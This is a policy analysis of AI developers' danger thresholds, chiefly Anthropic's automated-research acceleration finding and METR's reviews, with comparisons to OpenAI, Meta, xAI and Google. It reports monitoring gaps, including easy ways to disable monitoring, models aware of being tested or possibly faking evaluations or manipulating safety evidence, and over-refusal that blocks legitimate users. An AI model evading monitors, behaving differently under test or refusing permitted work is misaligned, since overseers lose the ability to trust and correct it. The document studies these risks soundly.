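Anthropic described the April revision as mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes. The threshold now covers any field where fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

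Either of two findings is enough to meet the threshold:

- **Substitution:** the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

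The normal rate is the pace of progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic must compare current progress with both the pace it would expect without that help and the fastest pace it has sustained, over at least three generations of models. A jump from one unusually good model is therefore not enough.

Under the July revision, AI tools do not meet the acceleration test if they only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic reasoned that such progress might simply stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the test.

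The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date of the August Risk Report's assessment of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but did not object to its substance.

### What doubled progress means

Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scale-up", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In the policy's example, a company trains with three times as much computing power as a year earlier and its algorithms are three times as efficient, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9-fold.

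Doubled progress means two years of 9-fold gains in one year. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the total is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less than this. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement. At the normal rate of threefold a year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

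*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation to include the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. An extra hour of their work contributes less if the number of experiments stays the same. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that speed would take about four times as much labour, and tripling it would take about nine times as much.

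The requirement also grows over time, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at double the old rate, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

These figures explain why staff can feel far more productive while AI models improve only a little faster. Under the same model, doubling every researcher's productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

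A doubling is also far short of the scenario that most worries Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, that scenario is an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in one year, or about 3 to 10.5 years of progress at the normal rate in the policy's example. Anthropic therefore treats the threshold as a "potential early warning" of the danger.

### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

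Anthropic had earlier found that its models did not meet the threshold, but this conclusion became harder to support as the models improved. By February 2026, the models scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that the company could no longer use those tests to show they were safely below the threshold. To assess Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

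The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 people surveyed initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

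The nonprofit METR published its criticism in May. It found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. Because Anthropic planned to correct the report, METR published one review of the original and another that anticipated the correction.

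In the second, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the miscount is no longer an issue, but larger problems remain. The lowest answer option ranged from no chance to almost 50 percent, so if an employee saw a 40 percent chance that the model could do a junior colleague's job, that answer would have counted as evidence that it could not. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter their own figure.

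In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that their answers were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and asked them about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own controlled trials with software developers had shown how difficult this is.

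METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could greatly speed up research without doing so. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people decided what to study. This objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic's policy already recognised dramatic acceleration as a danger, but its main evidence hardly addressed that danger.

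METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

The review itself was not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it did not do so and removed nothing.

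### Just under two, August 2026

By August, Anthropic was assessing the pace of progress directly. It wrote in its public Risk Report that, as of 15 July, leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

The version Anthropic gave METR was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate at a factor of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

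Models that could replace Anthropic's research staff looked further away. To measure progress toward this, Anthropic had models diagnose research and engineering problems that its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. It estimated that a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85 percent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

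Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields and found little. One person it interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 percent. In biotechnology, slow physical work still limited the pace.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

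Under the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would be an effective scale-up of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. "Less than a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate, but it obscured how close the call was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

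### METR's estimate for October

METR published a broader study the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It did not request or receive access to try unreleased ones.

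Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

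Several things could make this look more or less like a real doubling:

- **Unreleased models** make a lasting change more plausible. With public models alone, the data could show a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos Preview.
- **Other developers' models** lower the estimate to 1.4 when METR includes them. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.
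- **A slow period before late 2025** may exaggerate the later increase. This matters for Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires double the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, not merely double a recent average.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. The policy does not require AI to account for the whole doubling, so an 80 percent share would be enough.

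The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they could now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls of staff, the average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of what a sustained doubling would require. However, METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and its earlier criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey also applies to them.

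News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic announced its own conclusion through the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it revised twice in just over two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions:

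- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

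Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow AI safety therefore had to learn about one of the company's most important safety findings from a document for investors.

On 9 November, the day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

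The two statements can both be true because the system card is about one model, while the acceleration test is about the pace of progress across many models and can include progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made. A company can therefore meet the threshold before any single model meets it.

Acting on forecasts makes sense here because benchmarks measure finished models, so an acceleration appears in the scores only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic had just admitted to noticing one such acceleration too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result, and Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

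### What the finding requires of Anthropic

The finding does not oblige Anthropic to stop, since the company removed its general promise to pause in February. Instead, Anthropic has a list of measures that it plans to take whatever its competitors do:

- Complete ambitious and possibly unconventional security research aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models.
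- Test its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and by trying to fool its own auditing methods.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programs combined.
- Publish its progress in Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

Anthropic wrote in August that it planned to complete the security, logging, alignment and jailbreak work by the time its models reached the threshold. It reported in October that it had met the jailbreak goal for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. It has not published anything showing that it had finished the rest by 10 November. In the filing, the company says only that it is "evaluating the implications" and will report further.

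Anthropic's monitoring still had large gaps in the summer. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, one automated monitor checked all output from the most common tools for running AI agents inside the company. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, covered only a quarter of the cases where a model might take an important action. Staff reviewed about 50 of the most concerning records each week, and Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing its list, and that completing it would not be enough.

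Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further, though it does not promise to follow them alone. They include security that would probably have to reach SL4 and protection against a developer's own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends that developers consider whether their models have manipulated the evidence in the safety argument, since AI may by then have done much of the research behind it.

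The wording of the finding could also affect when some duties begin. Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through expected models, it could argue that this requirement does not apply yet, although it also promises outside review in its list of planned measures.

Its promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors applies earlier, when it "will imminently develop" such a model. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model to work on alignment and security. That work overlaps with the list, whether or not the finding prompted the delay.

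### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed much of the supporting evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its finding on five days later, and analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further.

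Anthropic explained the redactions by saying the details could help other AI developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish also said the details were commercially sensitive.

The safety reason is plausible, because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to limit. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

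METR could describe the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, and it had better access than in its earlier review of a survey of 16 people. Both improvements depend on Anthropic continuing to cooperate.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She called the study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, because a simple extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. The published data show one change of pace rather than a series of increases, so compounding is the weakest part of that extrapolation.

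Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised. Six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and Mowshowitz asked why people had not believed the companies' own warnings. He praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wished it had redacted less, and he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company for the full evidence.

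### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

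OpenAI's High threshold measures how much help researchers get, while Anthropic's acceleration test measures how much faster AI progresses as a result. If giving every researcher an assistant doubled research labour, Cotra's model and the policy's 9-fold example would together predict overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. On that rough estimate, a company should reach OpenAI's High threshold well before Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than either.

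OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6 Astra below High in September 2026, although Astra had built a browser exploit in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that few mid-career engineers could have managed. Success in hacking is easy to verify, but a research engineer must often decide which experiment is worth running and whether to trust a result. METR likewise limited its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

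People at OpenAI have also described automated research as close. A joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warns that capabilities could develop too quickly for people to understand or control. Google and OpenAI backed the statement, as did the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

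OpenAI's statement about what may come soon is consistent with its rating, which covers one existing model. Anthropic's policy lets it count expected progress, so the same outlook could lead Anthropic to announce that it had met its threshold while OpenAI rated its model below High. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold also depends on the overall pace of progress, and in October the company reported no significant speed-up.

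A High rating would have required few new safeguards from OpenAI. It requires strong security controls, which the company's flagship models already needed because they were rated High in biology. But by giving the rating, OpenAI would have warned the public that AI was substantially helping its researchers, and that the next level up was Critical, which has a rule on halting development.

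## Which developers declared a threshold reached, and what it cost or gained them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each declared that a model reached one of their danger thresholds, or that they could not rule it out. Google DeepMind came close once. xAI has reported only that its models fell below its thresholds. The table lists the first finding in each area, and a later finding if it went further.

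| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025: precautionary | No threshold | 10 November 2026: met, based on expected models |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025: High, precautionary | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026: High, precautionary. GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026: Critical, definite | Not met (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
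| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025: not ruled out, later "not met" | Not met, but past the alert threshold since spring 2025 | Not met (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 28 April 2026: High, precautionary | Not met | Not met |
| xAI | Not met (Grok 4.5, July 2026) | No finding | No finding |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | No framework on METR's list | No framework on METR's list | No framework on METR's list |

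### Meta's thresholds and Muse Spark

Meta published its first framework in early 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized it for "ambiguous and narrow thresholds". By April 2026 Meta had replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which it added loss of control as a risk and promised a public safety report for each major release.

Meta writes threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, then tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of them. In biology and chemistry, the scenarios range from small groups with little skill making known weapons to well-funded experts developing new ones. In one cybersecurity scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. Meta lists AI research under loss of control, in a scenario where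 new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them.

A model then gets one of three ratings before safeguards:

- **Moderate or lower:** it could not substantially contribute to any scenario, and Meta can release it.
- **High:** releasing it could substantially contribute to at least one. Meta must first add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** developing it further could itself contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. Meta continues development only if safeguards bring the risk down.

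Meta promises to protect the weights of Critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its rule for High models has no such qualification, so as written, cost can limit the protection of the more dangerous models. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign these ratings, and the Chief AI Officer also approves releases.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the model a High risk rating in biology and chemistry because the company was "unable to rule out" that it could contribute to a harmful scenario. Meta added safeguards, lowered the rating to moderate, and released the model in its Meta AI assistant. In Meta's tests, the finished product refused 98 percent of hazardous biology requests, compared with 95 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59 percent for Google's Gemini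 3.1 Pro.

Muse Spark's moderate rating in cybersecurity is plausible. It scored 43.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with an earlier 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6. It also solved none of ten simulated attack scenarios, while GPT-5.4 had solved five of eleven in an earlier version of the test.

The moderate rating for loss of control is less well supported. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. But one of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios is that tests stop predicting how a model behaves in use, and the company admitted that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole evaluation look credible.

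Meta kept the same ratings for a version that coordinates several agents, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. In July, Meta published a report on Muse Spark 1.1 that covered the same three areas.

### xAI's thresholds and the Grok models

xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, has changed its thresholds more than Meta has:

| Version | Thresholds |
|---|---|
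| February 2025 (draft) | A placeholder of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a virology test where experts average 22.1% |
| August 2025 | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure |
| December 2025 | The same two limits |
| June 2026 | Mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers |

The placeholder value in xAI's draft (2025) was only an example, and the company may have meant it for a model with its filters on. Grok 4 later scored more than three times that value without filters.

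The two limits that xAI (2025) adopted in August concern a model's behavior rather than its abilities. Grok could become much better at virology without crossing either, as long as it kept refusing harmful requests. This is partly reasonable, since users encounter the model with its safeguards on. But such limits don't measure what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get from the model, and they don't require better security as models improve. The honesty limit was also so loose that Grok 4 passed despite lying 43 percent of the time on the test.

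In April 2026, xAI responded to Grok 4.20's biology scores by adding filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A company would take similar steps after a precautionary declaration, but xAI did not declare that the model had reached a threshold. It dismissed the cybersecurity risk because the model did not "exceed the current frontier of capabilities". That was true, since Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of a set of hacking challenges on which Opus 4.6 had scored 93 percent. But by that reasoning, any company slightly behind the leader could dismiss the risk.

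By June, xAI considered cyberattacks a core risk. Its new framework describes frontier models as already "sufficient to provide meaningful uplift in reconnaissance, exploit development" and attack planning. Neither later model card reports whether Grok had reached a cybersecurity threshold.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's biology knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, also places that model below the safety thresholds and refers readers to the framework for their definition. The framework in force gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check either claim, though xAI may have internal figures.

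xAI was not about to break its old limits when it removed them. Grok 4.20 had lied 27 percent of the time, well below half. The June framework borrows its structure and terms from the EU's code of practice, which may be the whole explanation. Still, a published number is the easiest promise to enforce under California's SB 53.

### Similar scores, different verdicts

Meta reported running the same ten biology and chemistry tests on three companies' models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on five and tied with Meta's Muse Spark for the top score on another. Muse Spark led on the other four, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led on none. Yet Meta and OpenAI rated their models High, while Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not even reached its early warning level.

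The Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems, shows a similar mismatch across more companies:

| Model | Score | Tester | Developer's finding on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 22.1% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | Meta | Not met |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | Meta | High, precautionary |
| Muse Spark | 49.7% | Meta | High, precautionary |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | xAI | No threshold named |
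| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic | Lower threshold treated as met, higher one not met |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI | Not met |

The companies run this test differently, so small gaps between scores mean little. xAI itself has published scores for Grok 4 ranging from 55 to 71 percent. But the developer of the highest-scoring model in the table placed that model below the threshold.

Weaker models therefore cannot explain Google's verdict or xAI's. Google's verdict probably owes much to its definition, which depends on expected harm rather than on help to a novice. OpenAI and Meta also declared a threshold reached solely because they were unsure whether it had been. Because xAI has not published its definition, nobody outside the company can tell whether the definition is demanding or the company was reluctant to declare.

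Muse Spark was weaker than its rivals in cybersecurity, but Grok no longer is. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7 percent on CyberGym, against 83.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came after OpenAI had begun treating its models as High. The gap is too small to mean much, since xAI's two summer model cards give figures for GPT-5.5 that differ by eight points.

The companies differ most in how they treat a model's ability to do AI research. xAI lists results like the following under "R&D enablement", as something the model is good for, while Anthropic would treat them as evidence about a danger threshold. xAI gave models 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as debugging training systems, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 percent, compared with 53 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5. In a separate trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster.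 It tested 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses. They sped up two stages of the process by 1.5 and 3.1 percent.

### Chinese developers

Around the end of 2025, METR listed twelve developers with published frameworks, none of them from mainland China. A mainland Chinese company may have published a framework since. A developer without a published threshold has nothing to declare, so the lack of Chinese declarations reveals little about Chinese models.

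Those models are close enough to the frontier for the question to matter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Grok 4.6 on several of the coding tests in xAI's card. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the hardest steps in making biological weapons. One of them, which Meta did not name, scored 56 percent, ahead of Muse Spark's 50 percent. Meta's other comparison with open models, on social engineering, used three Chinese models.

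If an open-weight model does have the abilities that led Meta to declare a High rating, the safeguards on Muse Spark prevent less harm than they appear to. OpenAI anticipated this situation in its competitor clause.

### What declaring costs and earns

A developer that declares a threshold reached has to pay for safeguards, which also block some legitimate users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Meta could not report Opus 4.6's biology scores because the model refused too many of the test questions.

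Rivals can use such refusals in their marketing. xAI promised in both summer cards that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", apparently a criticism of Fable 5's fallbacks, though Anthropic's apps notify users of them. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) called the risk of refusing useful biology work "equally serious" to the risk of aiding an attacker. It cited an outside test in which Grok 4.6 was the only model to exceed 50 percent on both measures, refusing 59 percent of disguised dangerous tasks and completing 65 percent of routine ones.

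Declaring a threshold reached also brings alarming headlines, such as Semafor's about ChatGPT agent, and legal risk, since the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on its High rating. But a company may gain trust from governments, safety researchers and cautious customers, along with publicity for a model powerful enough to need safeguards.

### A made-up example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have similar models and neither can rule out that its model is dangerous. Each can declare and add safeguards, or stay silent and add none. All the numbers here are invented:

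- Each developer starts with a profit of 10.
- Declaring costs 3 in safeguards and lost users, and earns 1 in trust.
- If only one declares, business worth 2 moves from it to the silent one.
- Each unprotected model costs both developers 3 in expected damage, for example from an attack that turns the public against AI.

Each cell gives A's profit, then B's:

| | B declares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
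| **A declares** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **A stays silent** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B declares, A earns 9 by staying silent and 8 by declaring. If B stays silent, A earns 4 by staying silent and 3 by declaring. Either way, A earns 1 more by staying silent, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore stay silent and earn 4 each, although each would earn 8 if both declared.

If a rule fined either company 20 for hiding a possible danger, and the chance of getting caught were one in ten, the expected penalty would be 2. The payoffs for silence would fall from 9 and 4 to 7 and 2, making it better to declare whatever the other company does. Customers could have the same effect without a law. If their trust were worth 3 instead of 1, declaring would earn 10 or 5, compared with 9 or 4 for silence.

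Such a rule works only if it sets the same threshold for everyone, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own.

Google DeepMind and xAI have also added safeguards without declaring a threshold reached, an option the example leaves out. They take on some of the burden of protection but avoid the publicity and duties that a declaration would trigger. The public is safer than if they had neither declared nor added safeguards, but it gets less warning than a declaration would give.

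### How the incentives compare with events

Three of the five American developers declared a threshold reached, although the example predicts silence. One reason is that the first safeguards, which Anthropic found affordable, covered biology questions that few customers ask. Cybersecurity safeguards affect ordinary programming, which is a much larger business, and only OpenAI has declared a cybersecurity threshold reached. That fits the incentives, although Anthropic has no such threshold and Meta's model was weaker.

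In 2025, OpenAI declared a threshold reached eight weeks after Anthropic did, and two weeks later Google DeepMind left open whether Deep Think had reached one. Similar abilities appearing in several companies' models at about the same time are a likelier explanation than imitation, because OpenAI had been building its safeguards for more than a year and had warned in February that its models were near the threshold. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to declare, but not every company did the same. xAI had released Grok 4 eight days before ChatGPT agent and made no declaration, and Meta made its first almost a year after Anthropic. Anthropic notes that some companies have added classifiers like its own, but the joint action it had hoped for mostly did not happen.

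There is no good evidence that declaring a threshold reached reduced any company's sales. Large customers have not been deterred. KPMG, for example, has made Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay in training its next model. None of this shows what sales would have been without the declarations, since demand for AI was growing quickly and these companies had some of the best models. Musk was advertising Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster" and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so xAI was competing on price and speed with Anthropic, which had declared a threshold reached more than a year earlier.

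Governments did act in 2026, apparently because of what the models could do. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. The government had already directed Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so it had not declared one reached. A developer that stays silent to avoid government attention may therefore still attract it if its model is capable enough.

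### Independent ratings

Good outside ratings could be part of the reward for declaring a threshold reached. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the first company to declare, ranked first in five of six areas. But the experts graded much more than declarations, and they criticized Anthropic for its military work. That summer, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

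A company's high grade also doesn't show that its products are safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests models rather than company policies. It measures whether they refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. xAI's results in biology suggest that a company with a vague framework could score well. The index doesn't measure whether a company protected its weights or tested for a dangerous ability before release.

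*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the frameworks low scores. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It points out that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate change from a retreat unless companies publish a log of their changes with reasons.

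## How to tell recalibration from goalpost shifting

A developer has to revise its thresholds to correct mistakes in them, but if it can revise them whenever it likes, they don't bind it. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, often with marked-up copies that show each edit, yet people still disagree about which changes were improvements and which were retreats.

Recalibration means changing a threshold because of better evidence, while goalpost shifting means changing it to avoid an action it would have required. Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, so they have to judge from the circumstances of each change.

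### The case for revising thresholds

Developers wrote their first thresholds before they knew how to test for them. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A year later, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had also promised full tests every three months, but found that this schedule left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

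Some wording also turns out to be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is far easier. Anthropic specified the first meaning in April.

Companies also learn about new dangers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as after release, a need the Hugging Face attack had made obvious.

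According to Mowshowitz's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, concludes from problems like these that companies should avoid binding commitments because they don't yet know enough to choose them well.

### The case for suspicion

The company that writes a threshold also pays for the safeguards required when a model reaches it, and it sees the test results first. It can therefore learn that a threshold is about to become expensive, look for a flaw in it, and correct that flaw before anyone else knows a model was close. Most early thresholds had real flaws, so the company will usually have a credible reason for the change.

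Even an honest developer will tend to loosen its rules. Suppose it has 20 thresholds and has mistakenly set ten too low and ten too high. Models reach the low ones first. The developer investigates each alarm, correctly finds that the model isn't dangerous, and raises the threshold. The ten it set too high set off no alarms, so it has no prompt to review them. After ten correct revisions, its rules are looser than they would be if it had reviewed all 20.

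In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Such a review can include thresholds that no model has reached.

People also rely on these policies. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled hearing from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did so anyway, the scaling policy became the new reason not to worry, and then Anthropic weakened that too. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, defended the 2026 rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is trying out different ones.

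Habryka also thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considered unworkable, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promises. A new rule can be better than the old one even if the company adopted it to escape an obligation.

### Six tests

1. Did the change come before or after a model neared the threshold? A company that revises a rule early has less idea which of its products will benefit. The relevant date is when the company could see the problem coming, which may be months before the public could.
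2. Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it? Tightening a rule costs the company something and seldom calls for suspicion. Loosening one is only weak evidence of bad faith, since honest companies tend to do it too.
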